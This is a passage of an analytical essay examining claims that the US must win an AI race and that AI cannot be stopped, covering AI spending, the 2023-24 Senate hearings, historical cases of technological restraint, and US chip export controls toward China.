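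Aschenbrenner's fund peaked at $45 billion before almost collapsing in July 2026. Roytburg (2026) describes the near-collapse in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*. Aschenbrenner had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of the fund's own capital. When traders grew worried that spending on AI infrastructure was not producing clear returns, shares of some memory-chip companies fell 30 percent. Banks demanded more collateral, and he sold holdings to raise it, which pushed prices down further. Citadel, a larger hedge fund, bought most of his public holdings at more than 10 percent below their market value. The fund lost 67 percent in a month but was still up 80 percent for the year.

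By November 19, 2026, Aschenbrenner's fund, Situational Awareness, managed a little over $10 billion, including an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. Aschenbrenner was considering raising new money in 2027 and borrowing again. He had returned to public markets in September, buying more than $440 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian computing company. Those shares fell 58 percent in October, though Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* notes that the fund may have sold them by then.

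Aschenbrenner invested in line with his essay, which is some evidence that he believed its forecast of rising demand for computing. The investments also gave him a reason to want other people to believe it. The fund's profits and losses are little evidence for or against his claim that America must beat China, because the fund would have profited from a building boom whatever its cause.

### Spending for fear of coming second

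Company leaders often justify spending on AI by the danger of falling behind. In May 2024 Altman said he did not care whether OpenAI spent as much as $50 billion a year on the way to AGI (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI's Sam Altman doesn't care how much AGI will cost*). Chase Lochmiller, quoted in Brown's newsletter for The Information, compared the spending to the atomic bomb: "It's like when we split the atom: Who cared what that cost?" Lochmiller's company, Crusoe, builds data centers for Stargate and earns more when its customers don't worry about cost.

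Sundar Pichai, head of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the bigger risk. Both were thinking mainly of other companies, not of China. Their companies' capital spending, mostly on data centers and their equipment, rose steeply.

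| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, as forecast early that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alphabet** | $52.5 billion | $91.4 billion | $175–185 billion |
| **Meta** | $39.2 billion | $72.2 billion | $115–135 billion |

A 1980 model by the economist Gordon Tullock shows how such statements can make sense for each company and still lead to waste. Two companies compete for a prize worth *V*. If they spend *x* and *y*, the first wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*). When both choose their best response to each other, each spends *V*/4. With a prize of $100 billion, each spends $25 billion, has a 50% chance of winning, and can expect a profit of $25 billion.

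If they both spent only $5 billion, each would still have an even chance of winning and could expect a profit of $45 billion. But either could then raise its spending to about $17 billion and expect a profit of $60 billion, so spending would not stay at $5 billion each without an enforceable agreement. More competitors would waste more, with five companies together spending $80 billion on the same $100 billion prize.

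If the loser also suffers a loss *L*, such as the collapse of its existing business, each company spends (*V* + *L*)/4. When *V* and *L* are both $100 billion, each company spends $50 billion and can expect to lose $50 billion overall. Each still races, because staying out would mean losing $100 billion for certain. For a company like Google, whose search business could suffer if people turned to a rival's chatbot, underinvesting could be the greater risk even if the industry as a whole were spending too much.

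In the same model, if both companies believe the prize is worth $400 billion when it is really worth $100 billion, and the loser suffers no loss beyond its spending, each spends $100 billion and can expect to lose $50 billion. A race claim that promises everything to the winner encourages this overestimate. Arbel and Tokson doubt that the prize is so large, because AI products have few network effects, meaning that a product becomes little more valuable to each user as others join. They quote the title of an internal memo by a Google engineer, "We Have no Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI."

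In the model, spending only changes who wins. Real data centers are less wasteful because companies can rent out the computing power or use it for other products, as Pichai pointed out when he defended Alphabet's spending.

Companies can also overspend because they think too little about their rivals. In a 2015 study of cargo shipping, the economists Robin Greenwood and Samuel Hanson found that shipowners ordered many new ships when freight rates were high, apparently underestimating how many their competitors would order. The new ships then drove down earnings, and people who had invested during the boom got poor returns. Data center owners could make the same mistake if each planned for today's prices without allowing for what the others were building.

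### Did the claims bring in the money?

Most of these cases clearly involve a race claim, and often money clearly followed. It is much harder to establish that the claim caused the payment. The best evidence would be records of how officials and investors reached their decisions, but most are not public. The official's dismissal of Altman's warning as a sales pitch is a rare exception, and in that case the pitch seems to have failed.

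The timing suggests that demand for AI mattered more to private investors than race claims did. American fears of losing to China had been common since 2017, and Schmidt's commission reported in 2021, but the large increase in data center spending came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People could then see what the technology did, and companies began paying for it. Steady progress in the models gave investors another reason to expect customers to pay for more.

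The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 suggested that a Chinese rival was closer than many Americans had thought. That should have encouraged anyone who was investing to win a race, but Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 17 percent of its market value in one day because investors feared that cheaper models would need fewer chips. Alphabet and Meta still increased their budgets that year, perhaps because they feared falling behind or expected cheaper AI to attract more customers.

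Demand is also hard to separate from racing, because the race creates some of the demand. When one AI company orders chips to keep up with another, the chipmaker records the order as an ordinary sale. A race claim can therefore raise demand before any customer has bought an AI product. But the fall in AI shares in the summer of 2026 shows that investors did not consider the race enough reason to keep investing. In September, Trump was still telling reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", while the investors who had been selling were asking when the data centers would make a profit.

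## The US Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024 and the claim that AI cannot be stopped

Race claims help people ask for money, but the inevitability claim matters more for regulation, because a legislator who believes that nothing can stop AI has little reason to consider slowing it down. In 2023 and 2024, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on "Oversight of AI". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines how the technology industry influenced what senators said at these hearings.

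The hearings produced about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach sorted the witnesses by profession and grouped passages of their testimony by theme. Three beliefs came up repeatedly: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in line with American values. Leach concludes that industry witnesses promoted these beliefs and senators adopted them.

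Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but the study's own list of witnesses classifies only eight of the 21 as purely industry. It classifies a few others, such as the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, as both academic and industry. The rest include professors, media executives and New Hampshire's secretary of state.

### Did senators get the idea from the industry?

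William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the subcommittee that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle." Senator Cory Booker likewise said "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle." Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of proposals to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the situation to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcers.

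Booker made his remark on May 16, 2023, and Blumenthal made his on July 25, so neither senator can have picked up the idea from Dally's testimony on September 12. Sam Altman of OpenAI appeared at the May hearing, but Leach acknowledges that Altman never explicitly called AI inevitable. Altman contrasted giving society time to adjust with building a powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. Leach infers that Altman took the technology's arrival for granted.

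Blumenthal had also heard the opposing view. Two of the three witnesses at the July hearing, Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter that March calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. On the day of the hearing, the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the letter, argued in its *Oversight of AI Principles for Regulation Statement* (2023) that the federal government should be able to impose such a pause.

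Blumenthal's remark sounds more like a political forecast than a belief that technology has a fixed course. He had set aside a pause, but he still wanted regulation. "The urgency here demands action," he said in his opening remarks, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal. In September he and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, proposed a licensing system for developers of the most sophisticated models, which would give the government some control over who could build them.

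There is better evidence that a claim about AI's benefits spread from a witness to a senator. In May, Altman said that AI might one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not. In July, Blumenthal gave the same two examples of AI's "enormously productive uses" without the caveat. But both examples were already common in discussions of AI, so he could have heard them elsewhere.

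### What Dally was arguing for

Leach groups Dally with industry witnesses who thought limiting AI by law was neither possible nor desirable, but Dally's written testimony is more moderate. In *Testimony of Bill Dally* (2023), he supported licensing for AI services in high-risk fields such as medicine. He used the genie metaphor to argue that safety rules would work only if every major power took part, because algorithms are public and anyone can send software around the world. But a country that accepts this argument could wait a long time before acting on its own.

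Dally's other reason was that "no nation, and certainly no company, controls a 'chokepoint' to AI development." Nvidia had a strong interest in this claim. The US government had been restricting exports of Nvidia's best chips to China since October 2022, and the case for such restrictions depends on buyers having no good alternative. Yet Dally also told the senators that more than 40,000 companies used Nvidia's platforms and that OpenAI had run GPT-3 on thousands of Nvidia chips.

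Leach finds a contradiction in the industry's testimony as a whole, since witnesses described AI as unstoppable but also as so fragile that strict rules would make it stagnate. The two ideas are compatible if the witnesses meant that strict American rules would merely move the work abroad. In that case, the claim that AI is inevitable depends on what other countries would do.

### Studies of manifestos and executives' essays

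Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, analyzed 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. Pérez-Urbina labeled sentences that expressed or challenged an excessive faith in technology as the answer to social problems, and scored each text by subtracting one count from the other. The executives' views differed widely, and after the release of ChatGPT they moved further apart while faith in technology generally grew stronger. The executives most often expressed this faith by combining promises of utopia with claims that progress was inevitable. With only 14 texts, though, a few unusually enthusiastic essays could account for much of the increase.

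In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare one manifesto from each of three camps: people who fear AI will wipe out humanity, people who want to accelerate AI development, and critics who focus on AI's present harms. They argue that all three treat AI's path as predetermined, which narrows the choices governments consider. Their own descriptions of the manifestos partly contradict this. The first, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks governments to halt AI or strictly control it. The third, from the Distributed AI Research Institute, defends people's right to refuse harmful systems.

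Oldenburg and Papyshev also describe a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach, who read policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable. Bareis and Katzenbach think such claims can be self-reinforcing, because governments that have made promises and investments need to show results.

Studies of this kind can show who makes the inevitability claim and what they use it to justify, but they are poor evidence that the claim changed a decision. To show that, a researcher would need to know what senators believed before the hearings, or find notes and draft bills showing that they dropped a proposal because of what a witness said. Pérez-Urbina makes no claim about effects on audiences, saying they are notoriously hard to establish. Leach claims an effect on senators, but the evidence consists of selected quotations, and the senators'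 quoted remarks about inevitability came before Dally's, so he could not have influenced them.

### The best case that AI cannot be stopped

Senators may have believed the claim simply because it seemed true to them. Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, make the fullest case for it. Besides the telephone and aluminum smelting, they cite the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain each got running in the spring of 1937. They quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought that several people normally make the same scientific discovery independently. They also estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, only two years before OpenAI trained the model.

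Some of their other examples are more relevant because they involve governments that tried to stop a technology from spreading. In the early nineteenth century Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip with a built-in back door, and the policy collapsed within five years. In both cases people only had to copy information, and a trained AI model is also information that a thief could copy in full.

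Falling costs strengthen the case that AI cannot be stopped. If algorithms keep improving at the threefold yearly rate that Aschenbrenner estimated, a model that costs $1 billion to train would cost about $12 million four years later, even if chips got no cheaper. Many more companies and governments could afford it, so a ban would have to cover more developers every year. Both the United States and China already have several capable developers.

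Barnett and colleagues have a stake in the conclusion through Mechanize, which sells simulated workplaces to the leading AI companies for training models on tasks such as debugging software. Its investors include Patrick Collison, who also backed Aschenbrenner's hedge fund. The AI researcher Kulveit guesses in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that when people stake their careers and fortunes on automation, their minds "will work really hard to not see the choice."

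Despite their essay's title, they accept that people may be able to delay a powerful technology or regulate its use, so they are arguing against a permanent ban but not against slowing development.

Drago challenges the historical evidence. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used wheels for transport, and the Greeks built a mechanical astronomical computer in the second century BC that nobody matched in complexity for well over a thousand years. Drago also thinks the theory cannot be disproved, because if nobody builds a technology, a believer can always say that it offered no decisive advantage or that somebody will build it later.

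Clancy's *Are Technologies Inevitable?* takes a position between the two. Clancy imagines rerunning history from the early days of our species and asks whether people would invent the same things. Chance and early leads have lasting effects, so policy can probably do a lot to change the timing, order and details of inventions. But Clancy suspects the major kinds of technology would appear eventually, partly because inventors can discover the same laws of nature by many routes.

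### Technologies that people held back

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. No country is known to have cloned a human, despite little explicit coordination between countries. Grace also notes that obstacles much smaller than a ban can cause long delays. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

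In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas describes many weapons that governments abandoned or never built, including radiological "death dust" and a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Between 31 and 38 states started or considered nuclear weapons programs, and most gave them up. Two of Maas's examples concern AI. In the early 1990s, the Pentagon's research agency ended a ten-year program to develop "machines that think". Early investment in a different approach may also have delayed neural networks, the basis of today's AI, by decades.

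Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons that appeared and not the ones that nobody built. But a technology that failed for technical reasons is not an example of restraint. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars in the early twentieth century to buyers who thought gasoline cars more masculine and better for touring, but the batteries of the time were also poor. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases and says many need much more analysis.

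Supersonic airliners show how mixed the motives for restricting a technology can be. Congress stopped funding an American one in 1971, and in 1973 US regulators banned civilian supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Concorde, built by Britain and France, carried passengers until 2003 but burned so much fuel that few airlines wanted it. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban. It had lasted half a century, but might have ended sooner if supersonic travel had been cheap.

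### How far the examples apply to AI

The table compares some of these technologies with frontier AI, using rough ratings of four features that affect how hard a technology is to restrain.

| | Military value | Profit | Who could build it | How easy it is to detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human cloning** | None | Small | Many laboratories | Hard |
| **Supersonic airliners** | Little | Doubtful | A few aircraft makers | Very easy |
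| **Nuclear power** | Indirect | Moderate | Dozens of countries | Easy |
| **Biological weapons** | Disputed | None | Many countries | Hard |
| **Nuclear weapons** | Very high | None | Dozens of countries | Fairly easy |
| **Frontier AI** | High | Potentially enormous | A few companies | Easy for large data centers, hard for research |

Frontier AI is the only technology in the table that offers both high military value and large profits. Maas notes that governments have found it easier to give up projects that took a long time to pay off and had no profitable uses along the way. AI companies can sell each model while they develop the next. Maas also thinks restraint was easier when one institution controlled the technology or the public disliked it, and considers both conditions weaker for AI.

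Some countries have restrained nuclear power, but the world as a whole has not. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while China continued to build new ones. China's construction matters little for climate or safety policy inside Germany, but a country that gave up AI for fear of a worldwide catastrophe would still be exposed to everyone else's systems.

Nuclear weapons are a harder case for believers in inevitability. Many states gave up the bomb even though their rivals or neighbors might one day build it, and only nine have it today. Some of the states that gave it up had an ally's promise of protection, which suggests that guarantees can weaken the incentive to race. But these states declined to copy a weapon that already existed, so their restraint does not show that the first nuclear powers could have agreed never to invent it.

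The secret Soviet biological weapons program violated a treaty that had no system of inspections, a warning that violations of an AI agreement could also go undetected. Violations would be easier to detect as long as training the most capable models required data centers too large to hide, but inspectors would find it much harder to detect a small team improving algorithms.

The closest precedent for pacing may be the pause in genetics that began in 1974, when leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the next year and agreed on safety rules, and most of the research resumed. A large biotechnology industry still developed. But the pause involved a fairly small scientific community, and few of its members had a fortune at stake.

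### Advanced chips as a chokepoint

Dally was right about algorithms when he said that nobody controlled a chokepoint, but not about chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of those chips. Cooperating governments could use this concentration to slow a country that refused to join an agreement, or to find out who had enough chips to train a frontier model.

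American lawmakers have proposed something similar for export controls. A House hearing transcript published by the U.S. Congress (2025) describes the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require advanced AI chips to verify their location and American companies to report any diversion they detect to the government. The location checks would make chips easier to track than software, which leaves no comparable trail when copied.

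Chip controls can delay AI but probably cannot prevent it permanently. Werner argued in 2024 that with enough time and effort, China could train advanced models on older chips, though less efficiently. Chinese developers could also build on models that companies such as Meta released for anyone to download. Better algorithms shorten the delay further by reducing the number of chips a developer needs. Chip controls also do not restrict the countries that impose them, which would have to restrain their own companies by other means.

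### "If I don't, someone else will"

The inevitability claim can also serve as an excuse. An engineer who believes a technology will do harm may still work on it, reasoning that somebody else would otherwise do it. Barnett and colleagues come close to this argument when they write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the revolution "ourselves, or to wait for others to initiate it". Drago calls this outlook "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who is saved, and objects that it leaves people blameless for what they choose to build.

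The British philosopher Jonathan Glover analyzed such excuses in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He separated the argument that someone else would do the harm anyway from the argument that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He answered the second by imagining 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans. If each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, no bandit does any villager noticeable harm, yet the village goes hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the total harm. Likewise, the thousands of people who build a dangerous AI could not all escape responsibility by saying their own part was tiny.

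The argument about replacement is harder to answer because it is sometimes true. Rotblat left Los Alamos, and his colleagues finished the bomb without him. Glover thought a person in this position should also consider side effects, such as how refusing might influence other people. Even when a refusal cannot prevent something, it may change when or how it happens.

Suppose a harmful technology will kill 1,200 people a year from the day it exists. If one team refuses to build it and the next team needs an extra month to finish, the technology still arrives, but the delay saves 100 lives. If the second team is more careless and its version kills 1,320 people a year, however, the extra deaths cancel that benefit after ten months. A developer that considers itself unusually careful can therefore argue that it should stay in the race. The argument depends on how much safer its work really is and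 on how soon a rival would replace it.

The AI industry's behavior suggests that some people are hard to replace. According to Drago, Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and, when he refused, reportedly added another half a billion. A company would not offer that much if it expected the next candidate to do the same work just as quickly. Companies may be even harder to replace. In Gan's model, a single company that slows down makes a catastrophe less likely, even if its rivals keep going.

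Grace suspects that people who worry about AI treat any delay short of forever as no delay at all. Barnett and colleagues avoid this mistake when they consider the benefits. They expect full automation to bring cures that greatly lengthen people's lives, and they want engineers to help it arrive sooner. If bringing the technology forward by a year is worth an engineer's effort, delaying it by a year is worth as much effort to someone who expects it to do more harm than good.

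## US chip export controls and the question whether China is racing

At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Tim Scott and Jensen Huang both said the United States must win the AI race, but they supported opposite policies on selling chips to China. Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said in his opening statement that "losing this race is not an option" and that if advanced chips were going to China, the flow had to be stopped for good (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang, the head of Nvidia, had long argued for selling advanced chips to China. He wrote in his prepared testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that "America must win the global AI competition" and that the country is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology.

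### The case for denying China chips

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the equipment for making them. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* lists three aims: to cut China off from advanced AI chips, to stop it from buying or making substitutes, and to protect American companies' revenue by still letting them sell weaker chips.

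A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and key officials became more worried about AGI. Transformer reports that they thought it might arrive soon and suddenly, and would give the first country to build it lasting dominance. If so, a delay of a year or two could decide the contest. The United States and its allies could impose such a delay because they controlled the supply of advanced chips.

Anthropic's argument also involves safety. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a group of democracies develop AI quickly and deny their rivals chips, then offer those rivals a share of the benefits if they became liberal democracies. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, describes a newer version. Anthropic and its allies believe the United States has only a limited time to use its lead in computing power before AI can build its own successors without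 human help. If that step is dangerous enough to justify slowing down, they argue, the United States can slow down only if China has to as well. The argument works only if American companies use their lead to be careful, and they could instead use it up racing one another.

The military case for controls doesn't depend on AGI, so someone who thinks AGI is decades away can still support them. US officials feared that China would use commercial chips for military purposes, and Senator Warren said at the hearing that she had never met an American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States.

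Anthropic sells AI models, not chips, so the controls cost it few sales. The controls also slow Chinese competitors, whose models are often free to download and cheaper to run. And because AI chips are scarce, American developers might get the chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China. Biden's officials had no such commercial interest, but Transformer points out that two think tanks that appear to have influenced them, CSET and RAND, received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to Anthropic. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.

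### The case for selling them

David Sacks and Nvidia measure winning by market share. Several of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". If AGI is not close, delaying China by a year matters less than whose chips and software the world uses.

*The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) explains that laboratories that write programs for Nvidia's software cannot easily switch, even to cheaper chips. Nvidia's rival AMD sold similar hardware for years and still lost the AI market. Sacks therefore thinks it is better to have Chinese AI run on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own. If Chinese developers have to use chips from a domestic company such as Huawei, they will fund its research and help it find faults, and it may eventually compete with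 Nvidia in other countries.

Supporters of selling US chips to China also hope that China's dependence on these chips would give Washington leverage, but that leverage would come from the threat to cut off supplies, a policy they oppose.

Nvidia has a clear financial interest in selling to China. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed data center products there in the quarter it reported in November 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Sacks's interests are less clear. Transformer lists him as an investor in Meta, Amazon and xAI, which need the same scarce chips as Chinese buyers, so sales to China could hurt them. Yet a trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also opposed tighter controls.

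The US government gained its own financial interest in chip sales to China in 2025, when it began demanding a share of the proceeds from chips it allowed Nvidia to sell there. A 25 percent share of $2.4 billion in sales would be $600 million.

### What Huang said about winning

In his 2026 testimony, Huang called an American win in AI "imperative for our national security and our economic prosperity." He had earlier told CNN that it "does not matter" whether China or the United States "gets there first," according to *China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that attacks him for the remark.

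He may have had two different contests in mind, since a country could be second to develop some kind of AI and still supply most of the world's chips. Either statement supports selling chips to China. If it doesn't matter who develops AI first, there is less reason for export controls, and if America wins by spreading its technology, the controls hinder that.

Huang's account of smuggling changed too. In May 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" to China and noted that one of Nvidia's systems weighs nearly two tonnes. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that in December 2026 he told senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He also said he had probably become aware of possible smuggling around 2025, so it is unclear whether he already knew about it when he denied it.

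### How the policy changed

The table shows the main changes to chip controls. Most entries up to August 2025 come from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

| | Main change |
|---|---|
| **October 2022** | Biden restricts sales to China of the best AI chips and chip-making equipment |
| **October 2023** | Biden extends the limits to chips that Nvidia had modified for China |
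| **January 2025** | Biden announces limits on sales to most countries, which Trump later withdraws |
| **Spring 2025** | Trump requires a license for the H20, Nvidia's newest modified chip |
| **August 2025** | Trump allows H20 sales in return for 15 percent of the proceeds |
| **December 2025** | Trump agrees to sales of the much more powerful H200 for 25 percent |
| **November 2026** | Trump restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centers |

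Nvidia designed its modified chips to fall just under each US export limit. The 2022 rules covered its A100 and H100 chips, so it produced versions that transferred data between chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. When the government restricted those too, Nvidia designed the H20. The government had intended to allow exports of weaker chips, but it set the limit high enough that Chinese developers could still train strong models on the chips it allowed.

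Trump's reversal on the H20 is one of the few cases with some evidence that a company's argument changed policy. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* cites a Congressional Research Service finding that Huang's advocacy and direct talks with Trump appear to have played a role. Trade was another factor, since China was withholding rare earth magnets from American companies and the United States eased some chip controls during tariff talks.

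The stricter rules of November 2026 followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying Chinese customers with computing power from restricted chips. According to McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, a newly created Singapore entity took over Megaspeed in November 2023, three weeks after the United States banned sales of such chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider four days later. Megaspeed had no customers or relevant experience, but it won a commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent the money on AI chips. Suppliers needed no license because it was formally a Singapore company. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips.

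Under the new rules, suppliers need a license to provide advanced chips to data centers that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies. Most sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a license too, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the rules would help protect "America's lead in the AI race", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). But politicians had been saying there was an AI race throughout the years when Chinese companies could rent these chips, so the scandal and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections that month explain the timing better.

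By early December 2026, the status of direct chip sales to China was unsettled. Nvidia had stopped shipping its Hopper chips, which include the H20 and H200, even though it had permission to sell some of them. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that, by a House committee's count, the government approved the sale of nearly 900,000 chips over six months, some of them to companies on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged ties to the Chinese military. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw no need for further limits on older Nvidia chips, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). McGuire expected Congress to pass a bill that would keep Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips out of China for at least another 18 months. McGuire also expected it to pass a bill banning sales of ASML's deep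 ultraviolet immersion machines, which are less advanced than its extreme ultraviolet machines.

### What each policy might achieve

The table shows Rhodium Group's forecasts of the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. In the looser scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent chips from large American cloud providers. In the stricter one, the United States stops H200 sales and successfully enforces its rules on renting and smuggling.

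| | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Looser controls** | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| **Stricter controls** | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Huang argues that strict controls would push China to make its own chips faster. Even if he is right, and Chinese production grows slowly under looser controls but quickly under stricter ones, the American advantage in 2030 under these forecasts is fivefold with either policy. In 2027, the advantage is larger under stricter controls than under looser ones. His argument would therefore have to rest on what happens after 2030, when a self-sufficient China might sell chips to the rest of the world and Washington would have lost its leverage.

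The forecasts depend on how well the United States enforces its rules, and the Megaspeed case gives reason to doubt that enforcement. They also cover only chips, not the quality of AI models. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. A delay may seem enough to people who expect AI to start improving itself within a few years, but not to those who expect decades of gradual progress.

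### How close Chinese developers are

When people say that China is racing, they may mean that its AI is competitive, that it is trying to reach AGI first, or that it would keep going if others slowed down. Each could be true without the others.

There is good evidence that Chinese AI is competitive. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) used benchmark scores to calculate that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3, 2026. Kimi is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model. The best American open-weight model, from Amazon, was about six months behind. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, put the gap for open-weight models at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which covers only cybersecurity. China's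 true distance from the frontier is probably greater because American companies have more capable models they have not released, though Chinese companies may also be holding some back.

A three-month lag is shorter than China's shortage of chips would suggest. Rhodium Group estimates that China currently has roughly a sixth of the chips that the United States has. If chips and algorithms together improve tenfold a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, a developer with a sixth of its rival's chips would be about nine months behind. This is a rough calculation, since neither country spends all its computing power on training its best model. But it suggests that Chinese developers are using their chips more efficiently or learning from American models.

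The DeepSeek shock of January 2025 raised the same question. DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia's H800, a modified chip it could legally buy until the rules changed in October 2023. Opponents of export controls could say that the controls had failed or had taught Chinese engineers to do more with less. Supporters could reply that the first controls had left a loophole, and that a model's success on American chips did not justify selling more of them. The episode was consistent with both positions, but it showed that a Chinese laboratory could get close to the frontier within months, which is a reason not to expect controls to produce a lead of many years.

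Another explanation for the small gap, offered by American officials, is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that on September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of stronger American models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it in July as a standard technique. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

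If the American official is right, Chinese companies are good at following but may struggle to take the lead, because they cannot distill a model that nobody has built yet. They would also slow down somewhat if American companies released stronger models less often.

### Whether China is trying to reach AGI first

China's published plans offer little evidence that its government is racing to AGI. Transformer finds no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy. The initiative focuses on using AI throughout industry, most urgently to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence." The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which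 suggests wide usefulness more than a machine that overtakes humanity.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says the Chinese Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. He thinks China's AI+ plan closely matches the party's view of the technology six years earlier. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers to create AGI, while Chinese developers are racing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

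The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that their companies want AGI. But Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while OpenAI got $13 billion from Microsoft alone. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt that training ever-larger language models will lead to AGI, and believe that an AI would need a body to learn from the physical world.

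The Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralize the country's computing power, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state-led attempt at AGI. That is evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project, but it shows less about whether Chinese companies are pursuing AGI. American companies are doing so with private money, though the US government has not centralized computing power either.

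The lack of money and chips also makes it hard to tell whether China is racing. Chan attributes the Chinese approach both to constraints on the industry and to Beijing's priorities. If Chinese companies focus on efficiency mainly because they lack chips, selling them more chips could create the rival that the race claim describes. If they do so mainly because their customers want cheap and useful AI, few of them would have attempted AGI even without export controls. The controls have been in force since 2022, so nobody has seen what Chinese companies would have done without them.

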